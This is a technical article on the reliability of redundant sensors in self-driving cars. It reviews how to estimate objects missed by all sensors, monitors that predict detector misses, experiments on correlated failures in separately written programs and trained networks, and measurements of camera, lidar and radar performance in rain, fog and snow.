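Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The same method can estimate how many objects two sensors missed, if neither sensor reports phantoms. Suppose a camera and a lidar each report 900 objects, and 810 are on both lists. The camera found 90% of the lidar's objects, so if the errors are independent, it found 90% of all objects. That puts the total at 1,000 objects, of which both sensors missed 10. Now add 50 overturned lorries that neither detector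 recognises. The three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 1,000 objects, although both sensors have now missed 60.

More sensors make it possible to fit a model with more unknowns. If errors are independent, n sensors have 2n + 1 unknowns: a detection rate and a phantom rate for each sensor, plus the frequency of objects. The counts supply 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers. Two sensors therefore give three numbers for five unknowns, three sensors give seven for seven, and five sensors give 31 for 11. Five sensors provide enough numbers to estimate some dependence between errors as well, but an object that all five always miss looks the same in the counts as no object.

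In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) correctly estimated sensor reliabilities from synthetic data when their statistical model adequately described the dependence between sensors. They say the main challenge is checking that model without a reference. In 2018, Berk and colleagues had argued that radar, cameras and lidar should be only weakly dependent because they measure different physical quantities. That expectation is about the sensors and does not cover gaps in the training data of the networks that process their output.

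Results on real recordings are less exact. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* compares the estimates with a reference from high-resolution lidar and human labels, and finds the same order of magnitude. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, used data from the robotaxi company Waymo. Their estimates were close, but sensitive to the method's parameters. Such estimates could help a developer notice that one sensor is much worse than the others. They are too coarse for calculating the rate of joint misses, because an error of a factor of three in each sensor's miss rate becomes a factor of nine when two rates are multiplied.

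### Predicting misses from inside the network

Some monitors try to predict a miss from the detector's internal signals, without a second sensor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-based aircraft landing, scores monitors on the dangerous images they reject, the dangerous images they let through and the safe images they reject by mistake. These false alarms matter for cars too, because a car that brakes at every one is unusable.

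*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitored a lidar detector by summarising its network's activity over four frames, covering 1.5 seconds. A small second network used these summaries to predict whether the detector had missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector had missed at least one in 15% of the 6,019 test frames.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms among frames without a miss |
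|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80% setting, only about 22% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. Using one frame instead of four raised the false-alarm rate at the 95% setting from 76% to 82%. A version of the monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as current misses. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may be part of the reason. They recommend using the monitor to supplement other evidence, not as an alarm on its own.

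The detector's own confidence scores did worse than chance in the same test. A missed object may leave no candidate detection, so there is no low score to act as a warning. Frames with misses also tend to contain more objects, which probably raises the highest score in the frame.

A second network with broader training can do better. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the internal signals of a camera detector with those of a general-purpose image network and rejects images where the two diverge. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of all people but 84.5% of those in images the monitor accepted, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In images of rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor cut the share of people missed by 57% on ordinary photographs but by only 16% in bad weather.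 The photographs did not come from driving. The monitor also only identifies unreliable images, so a car would still need another way to find the people the detector missed.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried three methods that look for unfamiliar images, similar to the methods for detecting unfamiliar objects discussed later. These raised the figure to at most 65.5% on ordinary photographs, because detectors often miss people in familiar scenes.

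Both research groups trained their monitors on labelled examples of the detector's misses. If the labels omit overturned lorries, the monitor has no example of that miss to learn from either. Fault diagnosis has a similar gap because, according to Possenti and colleagues, most diagnostic models learn from data dominated by bad weather, with few real hardware or software faults. They add that fusion software can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is faulty or why, so the car may keep driving well with less sensing capacity in reserve. A later section covers the investigations of Tesla's degradation detection, which concern a car's ability to recognise such a loss.

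### Fixing what has been found

Once found, a consistent failure is usually easier to fix than noise. A developer can replay the recording of the overturned lorry, reproduce the miss every time, add similar lorries to the training data and check that the new version detects them. The recording can then become a permanent test for later versions, and every car in the fleet can receive the update. For sensor faults, Possenti and colleagues' toolkit offers four severity levels and repeatable timing, so developers can test two versions of their software against the same fault.

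Noise has no comparable remedy. Light reaches a camera as individual photons whose number varies by chance, and electronic circuits add further fluctuations. Better components and averaging over more frames reduce the resulting errors but cannot eliminate them, and each extra frame takes time. Intermittent faults can be even harder to remedy, because a connector loosened by vibration may interrupt a sensor's data on the road but work perfectly in the workshop.

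A single repair achieves more when the blind spot contains fewer kinds of object. If the one object in 1,000 is always an overturned lorry, one repair removes nearly all the misses that remain after ten frames. If the blind spot is made up of 100 equally common kinds of object, each repair removes only 1% of those misses, and developers have to find every kind separately. When all the sensors miss an object and the labels omit it too, developers may not learn of the problem until a safety driver grabs the wheel or the car has a collision.

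## Experiments on whether separately trained networks make the same mistakes

In experiments, separately trained neural networks fail on many of the same inputs. Long before cars used neural networks, software engineers found the same pattern in programs that people had written separately.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *N-version programming*, several teams write software for the same task without contacting each other, and a computer acts on the majority output. If the programs fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether failures are independent, using missile-defence programs that decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor.

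Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

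Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number for independent programs with the same failure rates, and chance would rarely shift that by more than about 30. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program failed on all of those inputs. If the two had been independent, they would most likely never have failed together.

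About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification. They suggested that some parts of a task may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Difficulty would then act like rain in the earlier example, raising every program's failure rate on the same inputs.

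The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the task was small, the testing inadequate and the programming process "casual". They argued that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (about 1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. A later UCLA experiment had found few identical faults, but programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA group had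 tested for this. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led experiment that did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics were right that one small problem cannot settle the question for all software, as Knight and Leveson had said themselves. They also did not conclude that redundancy is useless. Groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 0.004% of inputs, some 17 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million, roughly 35 times less often still. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot establish independence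 at the reliability that life-critical software needs, much as measuring a tiny ρ takes too much driving.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault again concerned geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

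Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs by removing failures that occurred in only one program. In 68% of the possible groups of three, the majority never failed. Voting did not remove the common failures, so the remaining groups still failed 416 times per million inputs on average, about as often as a single program with the common fault.

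### Two networks, same or separate training data

A neural network learns from examples rather than from a written specification, so the obvious way to make two networks differ is to train them on different examples. Gottschalk and colleagues tried this in 2021 on two sets of small pictures. One contained handwritten letters, and the other, CIFAR10, contained colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and machine.

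Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks in eight combinations and repeated each combination ten times. The two networks in a pair had the same or separate training images, the same or different architectures, and the same or different methods of choosing the random starting weights. Every network received half of the training images, so that networks in pairs with shared data would not see more images than the others.

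| Images | Training data | Correlation of errors (ρ) | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR10 | Same | 0.74 | 72.2% | 23% |
| CIFAR10 | Separate | 0.65 | 66.2% | 26% |

The last column is calculated from ρ and the average accuracy using the formula for joint misses, and does not appear in the paper. Two networks with the same accuracy but independent errors would both be wrong on about 1% of the letters and 8% to 11% of the CIFAR10 pictures.

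Separate training data lowered the correlation (ρ) but hardly changed the share of letters that both networks got wrong. On CIFAR10, the share of images that both got wrong rose because each network had become less accurate. A developer who looked only at ρ would have mistaken the lower correlation for an improvement. Changing the architecture or the starting weights moved ρ by only about 0.01. But the architectures differed by just one layer, so this is weak evidence about networks of fundamentally different design.

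The experiment measured how often both networks were wrong, but not how often they gave the same wrong answer. If one network classifies a handwritten "g" as a "q" and the other classifies it as a "y", a monitor that compares them will raise an alarm. It will not raise one if two detectors both miss a pedestrian, because their outputs match.

### Why confident errors coincided most

A classification network gives each possible answer a probability. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all the answers are equally likely. They added the two networks' entropies for each image, sorted the images into eight equal groups from lowest total entropy to highest, and calculated ρ within each group.

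| Pair of networks | Group 1 (most confident) | Group 3 | Group 5 | Group 7 | Group 8 (least confident) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything the same | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Letters, everything different | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR10, everything the same | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR10, everything different | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

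"Everything" here means the training images, the architecture and the method of choosing starting weights. In the most confident group, if one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Checking confidence or comparing the two networks would miss these shared errors. The result does not show that confident errors were common, because a correlation of 1.0 can come from a handful of images and the paper does not say how many errors each group contained.

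The way the groups were formed may explain part of the pattern. An image enters the most confident group only if both networks are confident about it. If just one network is wrong about such an image, the two must be confident in different answers, which is probably rare for networks this similar.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. If a clear "g" is labelled "q", both networks will confidently read "g" and both will be marked wrong. Suppose that one label in 1,000 is wrong and that each network also makes a genuine mistake on one image in 100,000. The measured ρ is then about 0.99, even if the networks' genuine mistakes are independent. The published results do not show whether the cause is wrong labels or a real blind spot in both networks. Someone would have to look through the confident errors to find out.

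Missing labels have a similar effect on driving data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) combined several lidar networks and tested them on KITTI, a set of road recordings from Germany. At close range, 1,536 car detections passed a check for low uncertainty but matched no labelled object. The scoring counts all of these as errors, though some may be real cars that nobody labelled.

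### Forcing networks apart

Separate training data did not make errors independent, so Gottschalk and colleagues tried to train for independence directly by adding a penalty for shared mistakes. If one network misread a "g" as a "q", the penalty grew with the probability that the other network assigned to "q".

A mild penalty helped slightly. With two networks on the letters, it reduced ρ to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of their combined answer from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A very strong penalty brought ρ below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. The mild penalty reduced ρ from 0.44 to 0.07 among the letters the networks classified least confidently, but ρ stayed at 1.0 among those they classified most confidently, where a reduction mattered most.

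Adding more networks did not solve the problem either. With five ordinary networks, all five misread about 4% of the letters. If their errors were independent, five networks of the same accuracy would all misread fewer than ten letters in a million. A strong penalty reduced the average correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, partly by ruining some of the networks. One read only 39% of the letters correctly, while another still read 91%. Other penalties lowered the correlation to zero or below, but reaching zero made the networks worse, and the negative correlations helped even less than the first penalty.

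Changing the input had a much larger effect. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles, which stood in for five sensors, and trained a separate network on flat pictures from each angle. The average correlation was only about 0.25 without any penalty, and adding one brought no further benefit. Individually, the networks were right 70% to 82% of the time. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

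The five pictures came from one digital model rather than from road sensors, and the networks only had to identify a digit that was always present. Cameras, lidar and radar differ far more than five viewing angles do, which should make their errors less alike, but a wet road can affect them all in ways that the digital model leaves out. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their results are preliminary and do not apply directly to such sensors. The networks also made errors on roughly 10% to 30% of images, and errors that are thousands of times rarer might overlap more or less than these did. The experiments show that separate training is not enough reason to assume that networks make independent errors, but they don't provide a value of ρ that a developer could use for cars.

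### Detectors on driving data

Boschmann and Söffker ran a test closer to driving in *Complementary and situation sensitive object detection* (2022). They trained four lidar detectors on nuScenes, a large set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. One used the PointPillars architecture. The other three used CenterPoint and differed in how they divided the laser points into cells.

Each detector missed between 3.6% and 10.3% of the labelled cars. If their misses were independent, about 0.003% of the cars would have been missed by all four. The actual share was 2.5%, more than 800 times as high. The three CenterPoint detectors each missed 78% to 83% of the cars that PointPillars missed. Between any two CenterPoint detectors, the less accurate one missed 72% to 78% of the cars that the other missed. Switching to a different architecture therefore gave no extra protection here, which fits the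 results on small images. All four detectors used the same laser points, so a car that returned too few of them was hard for every network to detect.

The same test shows the risk of trusting any single detector. Boschmann and Söffker scored the detections by average precision, which falls when many of them are false. Car detections that all four detectors agreed on scored 97%, while those that only PointPillars reported scored 3%. A self-driving car that braked for every detection reported only by PointPillars would respond to a few more real vehicles, but it would also brake for many that weren't there.

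Cao and colleagues made the most direct measurement for two different sensors by comparing a camera detector with a lidar detector, also on nuScenes. The overall ρ was about 0.4, as noted in an earlier section. The table below breaks this result down by distance. The last two columns are calculated from the published detection rates.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | ρ |
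|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 19% | 16% | 5% | 3% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 43% | 31% | 20% | 13% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62% | 43% | 35% | 27% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77% | 62% | 58% | 48% | 0.51 |

Distance explains only some of the overall correlation, since the misses are also correlated within each distance band. The same calculation by type of object gives a ρ of about 0.5 for cars and trucks and about 0.3 for pedestrians and bicycles. Even so, 37% of pedestrians were missed by both detectors, compared with 23% of cars, because each detector missed so many pedestrians.

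The second sensor did help. The lidar detector found 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed, compared with the 60% expected if their misses were independent. The camera detector found 22% of the objects that the lidar detector missed, compared with an expected 46%. The camera was most useful for small objects. It alone detected 17% of traffic cones, but only 3% of trucks. *VaLID* (2024), a study on KITTI, also found that lidar and camera detectors often find objects that the other misses.

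These miss rates probably overstate how often a car would miss an object. Cao and colleagues included 187,544 labelled objects. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the official nuScenes scoring covers only about 122,000, because it leaves out distant objects and any that returned no lidar or radar signal. The official scoring excludes everything beyond 50 metres, including the objects in the last row of the table.

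The matching rule was also strict: a detection counted only if the predicted and labelled outlines, viewed from above, overlapped by at least 30% of their combined area. A detector that placed a pedestrian half a metre to one side could fail this test, even though the car would probably still brake. The number of joint misses also fell when Cao and colleagues swapped in stronger detectors, so the figures reflect the particular detectors as much as the sensors.

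Camera and lidar detectors miss pedestrians for some of the same reasons, but not all. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) examined which pedestrians three camera detectors and three lidar detectors missed on nuScenes. Distance mainly affected the camera detectors, while the lidar detectors depended more on whether a person was moving, standing, or sitting or lying down. All six did worse when something partly hid the pedestrian. A parked van that blocks a roof camera's view usually blocks the lidar beside it too. A better network cannot do much about that, but a sensor mounted elsewhere on the car might help. The study did not count how often a camera and a lidar detector missed the same person.

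Radar is the largest gap in this evidence. No comparable object-by-object measurement for camera, lidar and radar together appears to have been published. The shortage of data also affects safety analysis. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) uses data that did not come from an actual perception system for its example with two redundant sensors.

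## Measurements of cameras, lidar and radar in rain, fog and snow

Rain, fog and snow reach all of a car's sensors at once but affect them to different degrees. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the camera and the lidar barely weakens a radar echo, whereas wet dirt from the road can impair all three. Whether weather is a shared cause of failure therefore depends on the kind of weather and on whether the water is in the air, on the sensor or on the road.

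### What water does to each sensor

Droplets in the air scatter some of the light from a pedestrian away from the camera and scatter stray light into it, so the pedestrian fades into a grey background. In the standard model of this effect, contrast falls with distance d as e^(−βd), where β describes how quickly the air dims light. A lidar pulse fades in the same way, but it crosses the fog twice. The lidar may therefore miss distant objects, and it may also record false points where droplets near the car reflect enough light back to it.

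Radar waves at 77 gigahertz are about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are far too small to disturb them much, but raindrops, which are 0.5 to 5 millimetres across, can absorb and scatter them. Raindrops also produce their own echoes, called clutter, which compete with the echo from an object. *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (Li, Bamminger and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the ratio of the object's echo to the clutter. The ratio is proportional to how strongly the object reflects radar waves and falls with the square of its distance. A person reflects much less than a lorry, so heavy rain hides the person first. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) also lists pedestrians in heavy rain as a case where clutter degrades the radar signal.

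Water on the sensor can do more harm than water in the air, because the whole signal has to pass through it. Drops on a lens distort the image, and snow can cover the lens completely. A film of water on a radar's plastic cover absorbs radio waves, but *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a layer of ice has no impact. Snow on the cover may therefore do more harm once it starts to melt.

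A wet road interferes with sensors even after the rain has stopped. It reflects lights and sky into the camera, and its puddles deflect lidar pulses away from the car, so parts of the ground disappear from the point cloud. Spray from other vehicles can produce false radar detections.

### A lidar pulse in fog

The share of a lidar echo that survives the trip to an object at distance r and back is

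T = e^(−2αr)

where α, the extinction coefficient, plays the same role as β does for the camera. Engineers often give such losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the signal, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 40 metres ahead in fog with a visibility of 100 metres. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard formula in which light loses about 17/v dB per kilometre, where v is the visibility in kilometres. With a small correction for the laser's wavelength, the loss is 167 dB per kilometre, or an α of 0.0385 per metre. This makes T equal to e^(−3.08), or 0.046, so the lidar receives less than 5% of the echo it would in clear air. The camera keeps about 21% of the contrast because its light crosses the fog only once.

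The echo also weakens with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect the pedestrian at 150 metres in clear air would detect them at no more than 37 metres in this fog.

The same paper has constants for rain and for radar. They give the following losses for an object 40 metres away.

| Condition | Lidar echo lost | Radar echo lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 95% | 1% |
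| Rain, 25 mm per hour | 16% | 19% |
| Rain, 100 mm per hour | 35% | 43% |

Fog is therefore a shared cause of failure for the camera and the lidar, but it hardly affects the radar. In rain, the radar loses slightly more than the lidar. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found the same with its own model and added that neither sensor loses much.

*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* gives a lidar loss of 35 dB per kilometre in rain of 25 mm per hour, nearly four times the value behind the table. Its radar loss, 10 dB per kilometre, is close to the table's. The lidar figure assumes a visibility below 500 metres, for which the fog formula gives about the same loss. At that rate, the lidar would lose almost half its echo at 40 metres instead of 16%. This is still far less than the loss in fog, so much of the lidar's trouble in rain probably comes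 from false points and wet surfaces.

### Tests in chambers and on tracks

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested all three sensors in an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. They drove a white SUV towards the sensors from 20 metres away in dry air, in rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres.

The radar recorded many points from the SUV in every condition, but the fewest in heavy rain. It also detected raindrops up to 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres away in heavy rain. The lidar recorded about 14,000 points from the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. In fog, droplets around the lidar produced a ring of false points and kept the pulses from reaching the ground farther away.

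In fog, the camera's detection software reported much lower confidence until the SUV was close. At night it often missed the SUV altogether, but no headlights were shining on the SUV, so the test was harsher than most night driving. The foggy daytime images had the highest overall contrast, because fog in that hall spread the brightness values over a wider range. A degradation detector that relied on overall contrast alone would have rated fog as better than dry air.

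Weihmayr and colleagues used the same hall to test a lidar and a radar on a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres. Fog with a visibility of 20 or 6 metres impaired the lidar far more than the radar. The comparison favours the radar somewhat, because they required only one recurring radar point to count the dummy as detected, but ten lidar points. In the heaviest rain, the radar also recorded more points than expected within 15 metres, so some of the points attributed to the dummy may have come from the rain.

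Li, Bamminger and colleagues mounted a Mobileye camera, a Continental radar and a 16-beam RoboSense lidar on a test car and tested them outdoors in Austria, under a rain-making installation 100 metres long. Other cars drove ahead of the test car, changed lanes and cut in. The rain fell at 25 or 100 mm per hour in daylight, and at 25 mm per hour at night with good artificial lighting. The experiment produced 278 valid runs and more than 80,000 detections per sensor.

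The camera detected vehicles reliably out to about 100 metres and the radar out to about 200 metres. The lidar also reached 100 metres, but it tracked vehicles steadily only to about 30 metres. These distances are for all conditions combined, and the rain plant was too short to show how rain changes them.

For nearby vehicles under the rain plant, the researchers compared each sensor's estimate of sideways position with that of a reference system on the test car's roof. The table gives the width of the range that contains the middle half of the errors.

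| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.15 m | 0.33 m | 0.22 m |
| Day, wet road without rain | 0.15 m | 0.31 m | 0.19 m |
| Day, 25 mm per hour | 0.20 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m |
| Day, 100 mm per hour | 0.24 m | 0.36 m | 0.38 m |
| Night, dry | 0.14 m | 0.32 m | 0.17 m |
| Night, 25 mm per hour | 0.17 m | 0.33 m | 0.25 m |

Heavy rain increased the spread of the lidar's errors by about 70% and the camera's by about 55%, but the radar's by only 7%. The paper emphasises the average error, which for the lidar grew almost fivefold, from 1.5 to 7.3 centimetres. Those averages are so small compared with the spread that errors to the left and right must have cancelled out, so the spread is the better guide to accuracy. The averages do show an effect of the road surface, because with no rain falling, the camera's average error was 2 centimetres on a dry road and 11 centimetres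 on a wet one.

All three sensors produced more outliers, or extreme errors, in rain at night than on a dry day. The count rose from 140 to 265 for the camera, from 113 to 196 for the radar and from 115 to 227 for the lidar. This fits a shared cause, but the paper does not report whether the sensors' outliers occurred at the same moments. Wipers kept the camera's view clear.

Rain affected the radar least, but the radar was already the least accurate sensor. Its average sideways error over the full range of distances was 1.5 metres, enough to place a vehicle in the wrong lane, so it cannot simply replace a lidar that stops working in rain. The study measured only vehicles that the sensors had detected, so it does not show how many they missed.

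Artificial rain differs from real rain in its drop sizes and in how it varies from place to place. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (2026), Smith, Dudley and colleagues therefore exposed all three sensors to natural weather in England from January 2022 to March 2024, with fixed targets up to 250 metres away. They also used separate instruments to measure how much optical and microwave signals weakened across the site, to help separate losses in the air from the effects of wet surfaces.

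Smith and colleagues found that sensor performance often varied with rain rate or visibility, but wet sensor windows and wet targets made the relationship too uncertain to say exactly when a sensor becomes unreliable. This is a problem for operating limits such as "no driving above 50 mm per hour", which are based on the assumption that rain rate determines how well the sensors work.

Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, measured how much water and dirt weaken a radar signal. Three millilitres of water on a plastic plate weakened the signal by more than 20 dB each way where the water was thick. Because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, a loss of 6 dB each way halves the range, and a loss of 20 dB each way over the radar's whole cover would reduce it to a tenth.

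But the plate lay flat, and water runs off an upright cover. Engineers who measure rainfall with radio links between masts usually assume that a wet antenna cover causes a loss of only 1 to 2 dB, according to *A Review on Rainfall Measurement Based on Commercial Microwave Links*. On a car, a loss of that size each way would shorten the radar's range by 11% to 21%.

Mud could more plausibly block a radar, because it sticks to upright surfaces. Kang and colleagues measured losses of 10 to 13 dB in the wetter parts of fine mud and more than 20 dB in thick, coarse mud. Dry dust caused a loss of at most 3 dB. Wet dirt can also cover a camera lens and a lidar window, so, unlike fog, it can affect all three sensors.

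### Detection accuracy in real weather

Researchers use recordings from real roads to measure how well detectors recognise vehicles in bad weather. K-Radar, a widely used dataset, contains 34,944 frames from 58 drives in seven kinds of weather. It includes camera images, lidar points and data from a "4D" radar, which measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and speed.

*AW-MoE* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for several detectors on K-Radar. The table gives average precision for cars, in percent. A detection counts as correct if its outline seen from above overlaps the labelled one by at least 30%. RTNH has separate radar and lidar versions, while InterFusion and 3D-LRF combine the two sensors.

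| Detector | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only (RTNH) | 41 | 45 | 33 | 51 | 82 | 56 |
| Lidar only (RTNH) | 77 | 86 | 77 | 55 | 81 | 60 |
| Lidar and radar (InterFusion) | 77 | 84 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 46 |
| Lidar and radar (3D-LRF) | 84 | 95 | 78 | 61 | 89 | 75 |

The lidar detector scored higher in fog than in normal weather, although fog alone should lower its score. K-Radar's foggy drives were on different roads with different traffic, and may have been easier. Comparisons between detectors in the same weather are therefore more reliable than comparisons between kinds of weather.

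Lidar did much worse in sleet and heavy snow. Radar alone did worst in rain, as the physics would suggest, and its accuracy did not drop in snow, but it was low even in normal weather. Adding radar to lidar helped only when the fusion software used the radar well. 3D-LRF beat lidar alone by 15 points in heavy snow but by only 1 point in rain, while InterFusion did worse than lidar alone in every kind of bad weather in the table.

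### Adding a blocked camera

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the K-Radar drives by how much of the camera's view the weather blocked. The view was clear in 21 drives, partly blocked by rain, snow or fog in 28, and fully blocked in nine. They then added a camera to 3D-LRF and to L4DR, another detector that combines lidar and radar. The table again shows average precision for cars in a bird's-eye view, but with a stricter overlap threshold of 50%.

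| Detector | Clear view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The camera improved performance when its view was clear and reduced it when the view was blocked. With a fully blocked view, the camera lowered 3D-LRF's score by 13 points because the network used image noise as information about the road.

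RAF reduces this harm by estimating how reliable each part of the image is. During training, it compares image features with lidar and radar features from the same place, using labels that mark whole images as clear or blocked. On the road, it reduces the weight of unreliable parts to as little as 20%. When the camera was fully blocked, this brought both detectors back to roughly the accuracy they had without a camera. RAF does not estimate the reliability of the lidar or the radar, which Park and colleagues leave for future work.

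Lidar and radar together were least accurate in the drives where the camera images showed nothing. L4DR scored 18 points lower there than in the clear drives, and 3D-LRF scored 30 points lower. The weather that made the camera useless therefore seems to have also weakened its backup, the combination of lidar and radar. However, the comparison rests on nine drives, whose roads and traffic may also have been harder.

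Park and colleagues attribute the decline to lidar and radar returns both becoming sparse, often leaving only a few points on a vehicle. The low scores in sleet and heavy snow support this for lidar. The evidence for radar is weaker, since the radar-only detector showed no such decline in snow. The combined detectors may have done badly mainly because the lidar lost accuracy and the radar was too imprecise to compensate.

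Lin and colleagues also added camera images to their detector. When detections had to overlap the true object by 30% in three dimensions, the score rose by 0.5 points in normal weather but fell by 0.4 in rain and 0.3 in heavy snow. They found the camera more useful for identifying the weather, which it did correctly in 99% of cases.

### Lost signals or missing training data

A detector can fail in snow because the lidar receives no light from a car, which training cannot fix. It can also fail because the lidar receives points in a pattern that the network has rarely encountered, in which case training on more snow could solve the problem. One way to tell these causes apart is to keep the sensors the same and change the training.

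Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, did this by training L4DR on only normal weather, rain and sleet, then testing it on all seven kinds of weather. Lin and colleagues give results for L4DR trained on all the weather together. They also report results for AW-MoE, a version with a separate branch of the network for each kind of weather. The scores below use the same 50% overlap as above.

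| Training of L4DR | Normal | Heavy snow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, rain and sleet only | 68 | 32 | 37 |
| All weather, mixed | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| All weather, separate branches (AW-MoE) | 83 | 66 | 16 |

L4DR scored 37 points lower in heavy snow than in normal weather when its training data contained no heavy snow. Better training reduced the gap to 16 points, so more than half of the original gap did not come from lost signals. The remaining 16 points could come from lost signals, too few snowy examples or harder roads. This breakdown is approximate because the figures come from two papers whose training methods may differ in other ways.

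Withholding fog examples from training, by contrast, seems to have done little harm by itself. L4DR's score in fog fell from 90 to 81, but its score in normal weather, which was not withheld, fell by about as much.

When Li, Geng and colleagues trained the L4DR detector on normal weather and light snow, it scored 31 in heavy snow, no better than after training on rain and sleet. A developer who tests a car in light snow would therefore learn little about how it performs in a blizzard. The researchers' own method, which uses radar to help restore damaged lidar data, raised the score to 38.

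When Lin and colleagues gave L4DR extra training on one kind of weather, it improved in that weather and got worse in others. Training on all kinds of weather at once creates a different problem. K-Radar contains far more normal weather than bad weather, so a network trained on all of it learns mostly from normal driving.

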